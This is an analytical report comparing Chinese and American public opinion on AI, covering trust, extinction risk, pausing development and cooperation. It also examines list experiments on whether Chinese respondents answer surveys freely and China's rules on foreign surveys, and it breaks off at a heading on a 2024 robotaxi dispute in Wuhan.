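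The Melbourne survey provides less direct evidence of the same pattern. Employees in emerging economies, the group that includes China, were more hopeful than those in advanced economies that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated (39% against 23%). They were also more concerned about being left behind if they didn't use it (56% against 42%). Trust in AI also doesn't seem to be part of a general confidence about the future. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of Chinese respondents who thought the next generation would be better off fell 13 points from the previous year in Edelman's 2026 annual survey.

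Other results count against Qian's view. The Melbourne question asked about benefits "for you personally", so people who think AI is good for China but bad for themselves had little reason to answer favourably. More than 80% of Chinese respondents in that survey felt excited about AI, which is not how people usually feel about something they have to endure, like an operation. Only 26% of Chinese respondents told Edelman that "people like me" would be left behind, compared with 54% of Americans. The figure was 36% in the poorest quarter of the Chinese sample, still lower than the 47% in the richest quarter of the American sample.

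The last result is compatible with a weaker form of Qian's argument. People who fear being left behind by AI may be quite confident once they have adopted it, and Edelman asked what would happen to them, not what would happen if they ignored AI. But the result contradicts the idea that Chinese optimism is mostly disguised fear. Most respondents seem to expect real gains, and many of the same people feel that they can't refuse AI.

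The historical explanation has less support than the psychological one. Nigeria, Egypt and India also gave very favourable answers in the Melbourne survey, so China's layoffs aren't needed to explain such results. In Edelman's poll, trust in AI in China was 88% among people aged 18 to 34 and 86% among those over 55, although the younger group were small children or not yet born when the layoffs happened. Qian argues that the attitude has spread throughout Chinese society, which would explain the similar figures but makes the claim harder to test. A regional comparison could test it, because the layoffs were concentrated in the northeast and people there should therefore be more likely than people in the south to combine trust in AI with a sense of compulsion.

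### A question that could tell them apart

A better survey would ask how people would feel if the pressure to keep up disappeared. One simple version is whether an employee would still want to use AI if none of her colleagues did. Another would ask whether people would be relieved or disappointed if AI developed more slowly, with half the respondents, chosen at random, imagining a slowdown everywhere and the other half a slowdown only in China. The expected answers depend on why someone favours AI:

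| Reason for favouring AI | Slower everywhere | Slower only in China |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys it or expects to gain from it | Disappointed | Disappointed |
| Fears falling behind colleagues | Relieved | Relieved |
| Fears China falling behind | Relieved or indifferent | Alarmed |

People will often have more than one of these reasons, and their answers about an imaginary slowdown are a rough guide to how they would react to a real one. Knowing how many people fall into each group would still be more useful than another percentage for trust, because the three groups would respond differently if the government slowed AI. Enthusiasts would lose something they value. People who fear falling behind their colleagues might be grateful for the rest. Those who fear China falling behind would give conditional support. This last group may be large, since Chinese schools and official speeches have long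 taught that countries which fall behind get beaten.

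## A survey of Peking and Tsinghua students on extinction, pauses and cooperation

Very few surveys have asked people in China about human extinction or about pausing AI development. Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024) covers both. Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, China's most prestigious universities, between 18 and 20 April 2024. They based most of their questions on American polls, mainly an April 2023 poll of 2,444 adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which had reworked several questions from YouGov.

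These answers date from when GPT-4 was among the best AI models, so they are a poor guide to current beliefs. They are still one of the few direct comparisons of Chinese and American beliefs about extreme AI risk, though the results depend a good deal on how the questions were worded and who was asked.

### How the students took part

Corvino and Li recruited through Treehole, an online platform that each university restricts to its current students. Students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a payment, which varied at random from 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80). The researchers also asked for each student's university and checked IP addresses to exclude outsiders.

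These checks make it likely that the respondents were students, but they may not have been typical students, since anyone uninterested in AI could ignore the survey. About 60% were men. Neither university publishes its sex ratio, but indirect sources suggested that their students were also about 60% male, so the researchers did not weight the answers. Rethink Priorities also recruited online, but adjusted its results to match the American population in age, sex, race, income, education, party and state.

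A WeChat ID identifies a person, so a student with an unwelcome opinion had some reason to be careful. Corvino and Li thought this mattered most for their questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States. The students were not guarded about everything. When they ranked the AI risks that concerned them, 27% put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. (Some may have been thinking of companies rather than the state.)

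Translation was another difficulty. "Transformative AI", a common English term for AI that changes society as a whole, has no natural Chinese equivalent, so the researchers used "frontier AI" instead. That term could direct attention to the most advanced systems at the time rather than to much more powerful future ones, and so make the subject seem less alarming.

| Belief | Chinese students, April 2024 | US adults, April 2023 |
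|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree, 7% disagree | 48% more good, 31% more harm |
| Worried about AI in daily life | 31% | 28% |
| Little or no worry in daily life | 49% | 72% |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% agree, 6% disagree | 70% yes, 21% no |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree, 33% disagree | 67% at least moderately likely |
| AI threatens humanity (students) or will cause extinction (Americans) | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 9% at least moderately likely within 10 years, 22% within 50 |
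| Pause AI development for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against |

The American column gives Rethink Priorities' estimates. (The summary at the top of the students' survey prints 31% for regulation and 7% for doubts about safety without cooperation. These are misprints for 85.3% and 60.7%.)

### The threat to humanity

Whether the students seem more or less fearful than Americans depends on which American question is used for comparison. Corvino and Li compared the students' 17% with YouGov's 2023 poll, in which 44% of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities, polling at about the same time, got 22% when it asked about the next 50 years and 9% when it asked about the next 10.

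YouGov's question is the closest match to the students' question because neither set a time limit, but YouGov asked about likelihood. In the published English version, the students were asked how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", though they answered by agreeing or disagreeing. A student might think the threat is real without worrying about it. Rethink Priorities noticed a similar problem in another YouGov question, on which 46% said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Respondents could have been reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

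The differences in wording probably don't explain the whole gap between 17% and 44%. The students were asked about a threat rather than extinction, and about whether it could happen rather than whether it was likely. Both differences should have made agreement more common, but 64% of the students still disagreed.

The students were also less likely to believe that AI would surpass human intelligence, and people who doubt that have less reason to fear AI. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing AI better, were more doubtful than Peking students that it would surpass human intelligence.

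Both the students and the American public thought other threats were more likely than AI to cause extinction. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that its makers did not intend, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 4% of Americans chose AI as the most likely cause, fewer than chose any of the other four specific threats, while 42% chose nuclear war. The Americans could pick only one cause, so AI might have been many people's second choice. The students ranked every cause, and AI still came last when the researchers counted the lower rankings too.

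On the separate list of AI risks, however, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes from the students. This is consistent with their other answers, because votes were spread over so many risks that surveillance led with only 27%, and a worried minority could have put existential risk second.

### Good, harm and daily worry

The students were far more hopeful than Americans about AI's overall effect, but a similar share worried about it in daily life (31% of students and 28% of Americans). The table shows a larger gap in the share with little or no worry (49% of students and 72% of Americans), mostly because 20% of the students gave a neutral or uncertain answer, while the Americans had no neutral option. Excluding those students, 61% had little or no worry, still lower than the American 72%.

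Corvino and Li say they kept Rethink Priorities' exact wording for this question, but the published versions differ slightly. The American version covers AI's negative effects on respondents' lives and on society, while the student version covers its effects on respondents' own lives. Mentioning harm and society should, if anything, produce more worry, so this difference does not explain why the Americans seem calmer.

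People can think AI quite likely to cause extinction and still rarely think about it, as many do with nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' daily worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting net harm from it than with expecting extinction. This may be because harms such as losing a job are easier to imagine, and people may feel they can do something about them.

Wording has also greatly changed how Americans answer when asked whether AI will do more good than harm. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, only 9% expected more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll a few months later. That 39-point gap is larger than the 32-point gap between the American adults and the Chinese students. Monmouth described AI as computers that "can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind, and offered fewer answer options.

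The high proportion of men among the students matters much less. Of the men, 83% expected more good than harm, compared with 76% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the result would have been about 79% instead of 80%.

### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks, proposed a six-month pause in an open letter in March 2023. Between 58% and 61% of Americans supported the pause in YouGov's polls, and 51% did in the Rethink Priorities poll. Only 35% of the Chinese students were in favour a year later.

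Part of this difference may come from how the pollsters presented the idea. One version of YouGov's question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders, added that others disagreed, and found less support. The students' question, as published, mentioned no leaders, and by then the letter was no longer in the news. American men also opposed a pause about one and a half times as often as American women, so a mostly male sample would show slightly more opposition.

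The students were considering a worldwide pause, which would have stopped American laboratories too, so the 43% who opposed it could not have been objecting to China stopping alone. They may have thought AI's benefits too valuable to delay, or suspected that a pause would preserve the American lead. Presumably fewer than 35% would have supported a pause by China alone.

The Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation in Beijing, also surveyed Chinese opinion on a pause in 2023. Corvino and Li report that 27.4% of its Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. If respondents chose only one of these options, about 33% wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among the students.

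The centre's director, Zeng Yi, favours caution himself. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", he and a commentator from the party newspaper People's Daily discuss the dangers of AI far more capable than people. His centre is therefore unlikely to have designed its question to make a pause look unpopular. The interview also suggests that by 2026 someone in China could recommend going slowly without defying the official line.

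Support was much higher for rules than for a pause. In the same Chinese survey, 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance covering every large model used in social services. Among the students, 85% wanted the government to regulate AI. A smaller share of Americans, 70%, supported regulation in the Rethink Priorities poll, but they were asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In a 2022 poll by Harris and the research organisation MITRE, 82% of Americans supported government regulation of AI in general.

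A newer experiment comes closer to the trade-off behind a pause. In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* presented about 2,000 people in each of seven countries with pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.072). This is weaker evidence than outright opposition to slowing down would be, because respondents chose between two aims for regulation and no proposal would have halted AI development.

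### Elite students and the wider public

Students at Peking and Tsinghua differ from American adults in being elite students as well as in nationality, so Harvard students are a better American comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement.

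That 30-point gap within the United States is slightly wider than the 27-point gap on extinction between the Chinese students and the Americans in YouGov's poll. The comparison is rough because a priority for governments is not the same as a personal fear, and the two American surveys were months apart. But if elite students in China differ from the Chinese public as much as Harvard students seem to differ from the American public, most of the apparent national difference on extinction could disappear.

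Social position is a likelier explanation than youth for the students' low level of fear. Across the seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did. Students at Peking and Tsinghua can expect to join that group and to profit from AI. Youth is an unlikely explanation because, in the Rethink Priorities poll, younger Americans were more inclined than older ones to think extinction by AI at all likely.

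A Chinese poll from March 2024, a month before the students answered, also suggests that other people in China were more worried. The state-backed news outlet The Paper found that 63% of its respondents agreed that the continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) note in *The State of AI Safety in China*, a report for the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, that more than two-thirds of these respondents were under 35 and that the meaning of "loss of control" was unclear. People can also agree that something might happen without being very worried about it. The poll therefore can't show that 63% of the Chinese public feared uncontrollable AI, but it makes the students' 17% a doubtful guide to Chinese opinion in general.

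### Newer evidence from China and the United States

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public, nationally representative figure for how many people in China expect AI to cause extinction or loss of control. *The State of AI Safety in China* concluded in 2024 that no Chinese poll on AI had a fully representative sample, and that polls on the dangers of advanced AI were not representative at all. It tentatively suggested that the public thought advanced AI could cause human extinction but that the risk was controllable.

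The best evidence since then comes from *Beyond Killer Robots*, for which Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Ipsos set quotas for age, sex and region, so its Chinese sample is much broader than the student one, though it excludes people who are offline. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

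| Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity | 4.89 | 5.59 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment | 4.67 | 5.23 |
| AI will help parties manipulate voters | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | 4.20 | 5.27 |
| AI will help humanity deal with existential threats | 5.14 | 4.44 |

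The average respondent in China leaned towards agreeing that AI could threaten humanity, whereas most of the students had disagreed. In both countries, this statement received more agreement than those about the other three dangers, including job loss. The statement is easy to accept, however, because it concerns only "unchecked" development (*bu shou kongzhi de*, or "not under control", in the Chinese version). Someone who trusts the state to keep AI under control can agree with it and still feel safe, which would fit the tentative reading from 2024.

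Americans agreed more strongly, by 0.7 points, which is too large a difference to be chance. But it is small compared with the spread of answers within each country, where the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers fall from the average) is about 1.6 points. If answers roughly followed a bell curve in both countries, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would be more convinced of the danger than a randomly chosen American nearly four times out of ten.

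The national difference was larger, at 1.07 points, on the statement about losing control over our lives, where the average Chinese answer was barely above neutral. That statement also covers everyday algorithms, so it measures loss of control only loosely. Chinese respondents agreed more that AI would help humanity survive than that it could be a threat, while Americans agreed more that it could be a threat.

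The share of Americans concerned about AI as a threat to human survival was 46% in YouGov's 2023 poll and 73% in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, but the share who thought extinction likely was 44% in the YouGov poll and 27% among registered voters in The Argument's 2026 poll. The question wording differed in both comparisons, so neither is good evidence of a trend.

Chinese opinion may have changed more than these surveys show, because officials have begun to discuss AI risk. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. A student surveyed today would be more likely to have heard of the idea, and to know it as an official concern rather than a foreign one.

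### Chinese views on cooperation with the United States

Most of the students thought that safe AI would need cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li asked whether they agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 61% disagreed, while 26% agreed. Any tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would have lowered the share who disagreed. Some of the 61% may have thought that AI would be unsafe even with cooperation, but there can't have been many of them, because 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm.

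The answer also matched official policy. China's government announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and President Xi discussed AI with President Biden the following month, so a cautious student would have known that this answer was safe. The two governments held their first official talks on AI safety in May 2024, a few weeks after the survey.

No American poll had asked the same question. Corvino and Li compare the result with two polls from late 2023 by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American group. In one, 59% of voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% did not. In the other, 71% of adults disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. A person can consistently want a treaty with a rival and oppose selling it the means to compete. Neither result shows what Americans think about slowing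 down while China continues.

The wider Chinese public seems less attracted to international rules than the students' answer suggests. In the *Governing Artificial Intelligence* experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. In five other countries, including Germany and India, people preferred international rules. The researchers suggest that citizens of the two leading AI powers may be protecting a competitive position. However, people who prefer national rules may still support cooperation, since two governments could agree on limits that each enforces at home.

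In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Chinese respondents agreed more than Americans that international rules and cooperation help to secure peace (5.81 against 5.38 out of 7). But their trust in the United States to behave responsibly in the world averaged only 3.22, and Americans' trust in China averaged 2.90. With so little trust, any support for a joint limit on AI would probably be conditional.

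## Experiments on whether Chinese respondents answer freely

The reliability of Chinese survey results depends on whether people are willing to tell pollsters what they think. Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" to explain the rapid decline of the Soviet Union, where people had hidden their opposition. Political scientists have since measured it in China with experiments on support for the government. None of the experiments described below asked about AI, so they don't by themselves show whether people answer polls on AI freely.

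### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold an opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people approve of the government. She divides 2,000 respondents at random into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees three harmless statements: "I like spicy food", "I would rather take a train than a plane" and "I consider myself a sports fan". Each person says how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. The second group sees the same three statements plus "I approve of the government", and also gives only a number.

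For example, the first group might average 1.40 and the second 2.05. Because the groups are random, the second group should also average about 1.40 on the harmless statements. The remaining 0.65 comes from the fourth statement, so about 65% of people approve of the government. If 90% approve when asked directly, people overstate their approval by about 25 points.

A respondent in the second group who answers "zero" reveals that he doesn't approve of the government, whereas an answer of "two" reveals nothing about him. If he says "one" instead of "zero" to be safe, the experiment overstates approval. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements so that few people will reject all of them, for example by including both a love of parties and a love of quiet evenings.

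The method is imprecise. With two groups of 1,000 people, if people's numbers typically differ from their group's average by 0.8, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.8 × √(2/1000), or about 7 points either way. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of just over 1 point.

Careless answers can also be mistaken for fear. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on the short list and 2.0 on the long one, so as a group they seem to have a 50% approval rate. If 90% of respondents truly approve but a fifth pick at random, the experiment gives 82%, and the researcher mistakes the 8-point gap for falsification.

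### Estimates of hidden opposition

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey in China and found that people overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. In the version they published in 2019, they found that people overstated confidence in the central government by 25 points.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that respondents overstated their support for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) even more. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, with quotas for age, gender, income and province from the 2010 census. They report an average overstatement of 28.5 points in their introduction and 25.5 in their conclusion, and their results for individual questions fit 28.5 better.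 An analysis of 21 studies from various autocracies found an average of 14 points, and a study of support for Vladimir Putin in Russia found 7.

Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, doubted that the problem was that large. They surveyed 1,602 adults online between April and June 2018, just after China abolished the limit on presidential terms, and weighted the answers to match China's internet users. Respondents counted how many groups they trusted from a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. For some respondents, the list also included the central or the local government.

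Wenfang Tang ran the earliest of these experiments as part of a nationally representative face-to-face survey in 2012–13 and found almost no falsification.

| Study and date of survey | Opinion | Asked directly | List experiment | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trust the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust the central government | 90% | 77% | 14 points |
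| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust the local government | 72% | 67% | 5 points |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Support ending the presidential term limit | 60% | 37% | 23 points |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 points |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% | about 26 points |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | China's system of government is the best | 86% | just over 50% | about 35 points |

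When Carter and colleagues asked people directly whether they would protest against the government, 64% said no, and only 8% of those gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement may be due to chance. Nicholson and Huang's estimate that 77% trust the central government has a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 97%. That range includes both the roughly 65% that Carter and colleagues found for similar opinions and the 90% who expressed trust when asked directly. Of Nicholson and Huang's three weighted results, only the overstatement on term limits looks too large to be due to chance.

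The two teams differ more in their interpretations than in their results. Both found that most Chinese people support or trust the central government, even in a list experiment. Carter and colleagues conclude that scholars should stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China, while Nicholson and Huang consider the high level of trust largely genuine. They point out that their experiment did not find majority support for ending the term limit, so respondents were willing to express doubts, at least indirectly, and were probably not just approving of everything.

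Carter and colleagues suspect that fear affects even list experiments, because respondents may worry that someone is watching what they do online. Support was highest for the statement that names Xi and lowest for the one about the system in general, as would be expected if fear inflated support most where criticism is most dangerous. They therefore treat their estimates as upper limits on real support. But the same pattern would appear if people honestly thought better of Xi than of the system, and a list experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

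Tang's low figure has more specific explanations. Some of his harmless statements described behaviour that others could check, such as attending a sports match every week, which makes it easier to work out which statements a respondent's number includes. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have also reported that people sometimes count on their fingers. Both problems would make people more cautious, though opinion may also have changed between 2012 and 2020.

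Carelessness is unlikely to explain the largest estimates. Random answers alone could turn 90% into 65% only if more than 60% of respondents picked their numbers at random. Carter and colleagues left out the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and got much the same results when they also removed people who seemed inattentive.

The studies disagree about which respondents misstate their views most, which matters because the Chinese samples in AI surveys are unusually urban, educated and well off. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust and people with low incomes did not, perhaps because the better off have more to lose. Carter and colleagues found no consistent difference by income. Graduates and people who had left school early gave similar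 answers to their direct questions about the regime, but graduates showed more support in the list experiments, which would mean that graduates exaggerate less. It is therefore unclear whether the members of a Chinese online panel are more or less guarded than the rest of the country.

A list experiment also does not show why people misreport their views. Nicholson and Huang tried to find out by measuring "self-monitoring", which is how much people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. People who do this a lot overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, but they did not overstate their trust in local government or their support for ending the term limit any more than others. Fear is probably the main motive, but some people may praise the central government because it seems the proper thing to do.

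*In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) instead compares how often people skip questions about their regime with how often they skip harmless ones. In many autocracies, people skipped the regime questions no more often than people in democracies did, which suggests that such questions may not be very sensitive there. China could still be an exception. Carter and colleagues also object that the method offers little anonymity, and a frightened person may find it safer to give the approved answer than to skip.

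### How far the results apply to AI

People in China have less reason to hide doubts about a chatbot than about Xi Jinping. An experiment in Beijing by Dai (2014) found that people censor themselves especially on fundamental matters, and few people would consider the quality of an AI product fundamental. Chinese respondents have also readily told pollsters that AI makes them nervous or will probably take their job.

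But AI is also a national project that Xi has personally promoted, so someone who tells a pollster that AI will damage the economy is predicting that one of his policies will fail. In 2025, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and visited a centre for AI companies in Shanghai within days of each other (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2025). The government issued its "AI Plus" plan that August, and in October the proposals for the next five-year plan called for faster innovation in AI.

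The risk of falsification therefore depends on the question. It is probably lowest when people describe their own experience of a product, higher when they predict what AI will do for the country, and highest when they judge how the government controls or uses AI. The Melbourne study's question about laws and safeguards is close to asking whether the government does its job, so the high Chinese score on it deserves less confidence than the score for expected benefits.

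Social pressure may also keep people from answering freely, even if they don't fear the state. *Reputational Self-Censorship*, a study of discussions on the Chinese website Zhihu, examines how people withhold their views to avoid the disapproval of fellow citizens. This pressure should be weaker in an online survey, where other citizens can't see the answers, though people may still censor themselves out of habit.

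The politically safe answer is obvious when a survey asks people whether they support Xi, but not when it asks about the dangers of AI. Xi's study session covered both the development and the regulation of AI, so a cautious respondent could see worry about loss of control as either disloyal or responsible.

Neutral answers may hide some disapproval. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, 464 people said, when asked directly, that they neither supported nor opposed ending the term limit. The list experiment suggests that only about 44% of them supported it, though the estimate is very imprecise. Some of the Peking and Tsinghua students who gave neutral answers about worry may also have been hiding negative views.

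### A stress test of the optimism gap

The table shows how the comparison with the United States would change if Chinese respondents misreported their views on AI as much as their views on the regime. It shifts each Chinese figure from the 2026 Ipsos survey in the unfavourable direction, first by 14 points (the average for autocracies, and also Nicholson and Huang's estimate for the central government) and then by 25 points (roughly what the other two teams found). The American figures are unchanged.

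| Answer in 2026 | China, as reported | China, moved 14 points | China, moved 25 points | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 71% | 60% | 38% |
| AI makes me excited | 83% | 69% | 58% | 33% |
| AI will make the economy better | 77% | 63% | 52% | 24% |
| AI will make the job market better | 55% | 41% | 30% | 18% |
| AI makes me nervous | 40% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

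The optimism gap remains on all four favourable answers, though on benefits it falls from 47 points to 22. The difference in nervousness almost disappears, as 65% of Chinese respondents would be nervous, compared with 64% of Americans. Sampling problems also weaken the nervousness comparison most.

The Chinese sample's unusual education adds to the problem, but not enough to close the gap on benefits. In Ipsos's first survey, the average difference by education was 14 points. If Chinese people outside the panels were 14 points below the adjusted 60%, 46% of them would be favourable, still more than the American 38%. China would fall behind the United States if only 20% of people outside the panels were favourable and they made up more than 55% of adults.

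Moving the figures by 25 points is a severe assumption because it means people are as guarded about AI products as they are about the country's leader. Ipsos's results suggest that people can't be hiding nervousness about AI as thoroughly as they hide political opposition. According to the figures from Carter and colleagues, about 35% of people did not really agree that the government works for the people, but only 9% declined to agree when asked directly, so roughly three in four of the doubters hid their doubts. If three in four nervous people had also hidden their nervousness in the Ipsos survey, the 40% who admitted to it would be a quarter of the true total, which would then be an impossible 160% of the population.

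Even if everyone in China were nervous about AI, at most 60% of them could have hidden it. If 60% of people with doubts about AI's benefits also hid them, the 15% who did not give the favourable answer would be 40% of all doubters. Doubters would then make up 37.5% of the sample, leaving 62.5% with a favourable view, close to the 60% in the table.

This calculation is reassuring only if people hide doubts about benefits no more than they hide nervousness. If three in four people with such doubts hid them, the true favourable share in China would be about 40%, and the optimism gap would be 2 points. That much concealment seems unlikely for a question about products and services, but no experiment has ruled it out.

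A list experiment about AI could test fairly cheaply whether Chinese respondents answer freely. With 1,000 people, the size of the Ipsos sample, split into two groups of 500, and answers as varied as in the invented example, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The experiment could distinguish 40% from 65%, but it could not detect mild embarrassment about disliking AI.

### The rules for foreign surveys

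China restricts how foreign researchers can survey people there. The main rules are in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *涉外调查管理办法* (2004), or measures on foreign-related surveys. They cover any survey that a foreign organisation or person commissions, funds or helps carry out, and any survey whose data or results go to someone abroad.

Under the measures, a market survey collects information about the performance and prospects of goods and commercial services in the market. Any other collection of information about society, by questionnaire, interview or observation, is a social survey. Both must go through a licensed organisation, and foreigners may not conduct either directly. A social survey also needs the government's approval in advance.

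To get that approval, the licensed organisation must submit its contract with the foreign client, its survey plan and the questionnaire. Officials have 20 working days to decide and can take 10 more. The researchers need approval again to change a question. The application form, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *涉外社会调查项目申请表*, also has fields for a foreign client's nationality and employer.

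Chinese rules bar surveys that might endanger national security, harm national interests, undermine social stability or violate the basic principles of the constitution, among other things. These categories are so broad that a survey company can't easily predict what officials will reject. Fines for an unapproved social survey are modest, at 500 to 1,000 yuan ($70 to $140) for non-commercial work and at most 30,000 yuan ($4,200) for commercial work. But a licence lasts only three years, and applicants must have had no serious violation in the previous two. A company that depends on survey work therefore has good reason to leave out questions that might be rejected before any official sees them.

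The rules may also influence the answers. The first page of an approved social survey must show the licence number, the approving authority's name and the approval number, and state that taking part is voluntary. This notice is meant to show people that the survey is legitimate, but it also reminds them of the state just before they answer. Survey companies must keep personal information confidential, but they must also keep records of their foreign-related work and submit to official inspections.

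It isn't clear how officials classify surveys about AI. Questions about whether AI products excite people resemble market research, while questions about how well the government regulates AI look like social research. The measures don't deal with questionnaires that contain both.

These rules date from 2004, but the system is still in use. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's current specification for granting approvals, *行政许可事项实施规范*, relies on the 2004 measures and repeats their list of forbidden consequences. It no longer requires a copy of the organisation's licence, and it instructs officials to carry out spot checks and follow up reports of unapproved surveys. China amended its Statistics Law in September 2024. *统计法完成修改 进一步防范和惩治统计造假、提高统计科学性* (Peng, 2024), an article in the party newspaper People's Daily, reports that the amendment left the basic framework unchanged and concentrated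 on falsified statistics. In April 2025 the bureau's website still listed the approval of foreign-related social surveys among its services.

### Questions with no Chinese figure

Some of the most politically interesting results are missing for China. Ipsos's 2026 report has no Chinese figures for AI in national defence or for political advertisements made with AI. Stanford HAI's chart of trust in government regulation also omits China, although other charts in the chapter include Chinese answers from the same year's Ipsos data.

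Neither Ipsos nor Stanford HAI gives a reason for these gaps. Officials may have rejected the questions, or Ipsos may have left them out as a precaution. Ipsos may also have collected answers that it did not publish. Or it may have dropped the questions as irrelevant, since advertisements for rival candidates mean little in a country without competitive national elections.

Some companies can ask about such subjects in China. Ipsos itself questioned Chinese internet users about military AI for *Beyond Killer Robots*, weeks before the 2026 AI Monitor. In 2020, Carter and colleagues even found a market research company that would ask people whether they were willing to protest.

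Two Pew Research Center surveys on AI can't show whether Chinese respondents answer freely, because neither polled people in China. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 27% of people in the median of 25 countries outside China trusted China to regulate AI effectively. Pew asked about AI's effects on the world again in June 2026, but only in the United States.

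Ipsos found that Chinese people expect AI to help the economy, but its published results do not show how many trust the government to regulate AI or want it used in defence. Those opinions would probably matter more to a government considering restraint than excitement about products, so their absence makes it harder to judge how much room Chinese leaders have.

### Hidden opinions and controlled information

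List experiments are designed to reveal what people privately think, but they can't show what people would think if they had access to different information. Suppose a woman has read many reports about AI helping doctors but none about AI making dangerous mistakes, because censors removed those reports. When she says that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, she is saying what she believes, so a list experiment would not reveal a different opinion.

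Graduates' greater support for the regime was probably sincere, because it appeared in the Chinese list experiments. Carter and colleagues suggest that the party's changes to what students learn may have produced it, though they also mention a job market that has long favoured graduates from the Han majority. If the curriculum is the reason, the list experiments measured support that was in a sense genuine but came from political education.

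Researchers could give some respondents a report of an AI accident and compare their answers with everyone else's. That would measure how people react to one new fact on one day, but not what they would believe after years of reading critical journalism and arguing about it with friends. No survey technique can therefore recover the opinions people would have formed under a free press. Americans also get their information about AI from companies and media with their own interests, but no single authority can remove a story from all of these sources.

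Hidden opinions and opinions formed under censorship have different consequences for a government considering restraint on AI. If many Chinese people are hiding their worries about AI, restraint would be more popular than the polls suggest. The leadership might not know this, because people afraid to answer honestly would also give reassuring answers to the government's own pollsters. The worries could then surface suddenly, as hidden opposition did in the Soviet Union.

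If people are sincerely optimistic because they have heard mostly good news, there is no hidden demand for caution. But the government could probably create that demand by letting the media report more about AI's dangers, which would make restraint easier to defend. It has less control over what people learn from experience, such as when an employer replaces them with an AI system.

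## Driverless cars in China, public complaint and government response

Disputes over driverless cars provide evidence of Chinese opinion that doesn't come from polls. The best-known dispute concerns Apollo Go, a driverless taxi service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Its largest testing ground is Wuhan, a city of about 14 million people, which began letting the cars operate without a safety driver in 2022. Baidu attracted customers with low fares. According to Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*, a 10-kilometre trip in July 2024 cost 4 to 16 yuan ($0.55 to $2.20), compared with 18 to 30 yuan ($2.50 to $4) in an ordinary ride-hailing car.

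### The Wuhan dispute of 2024

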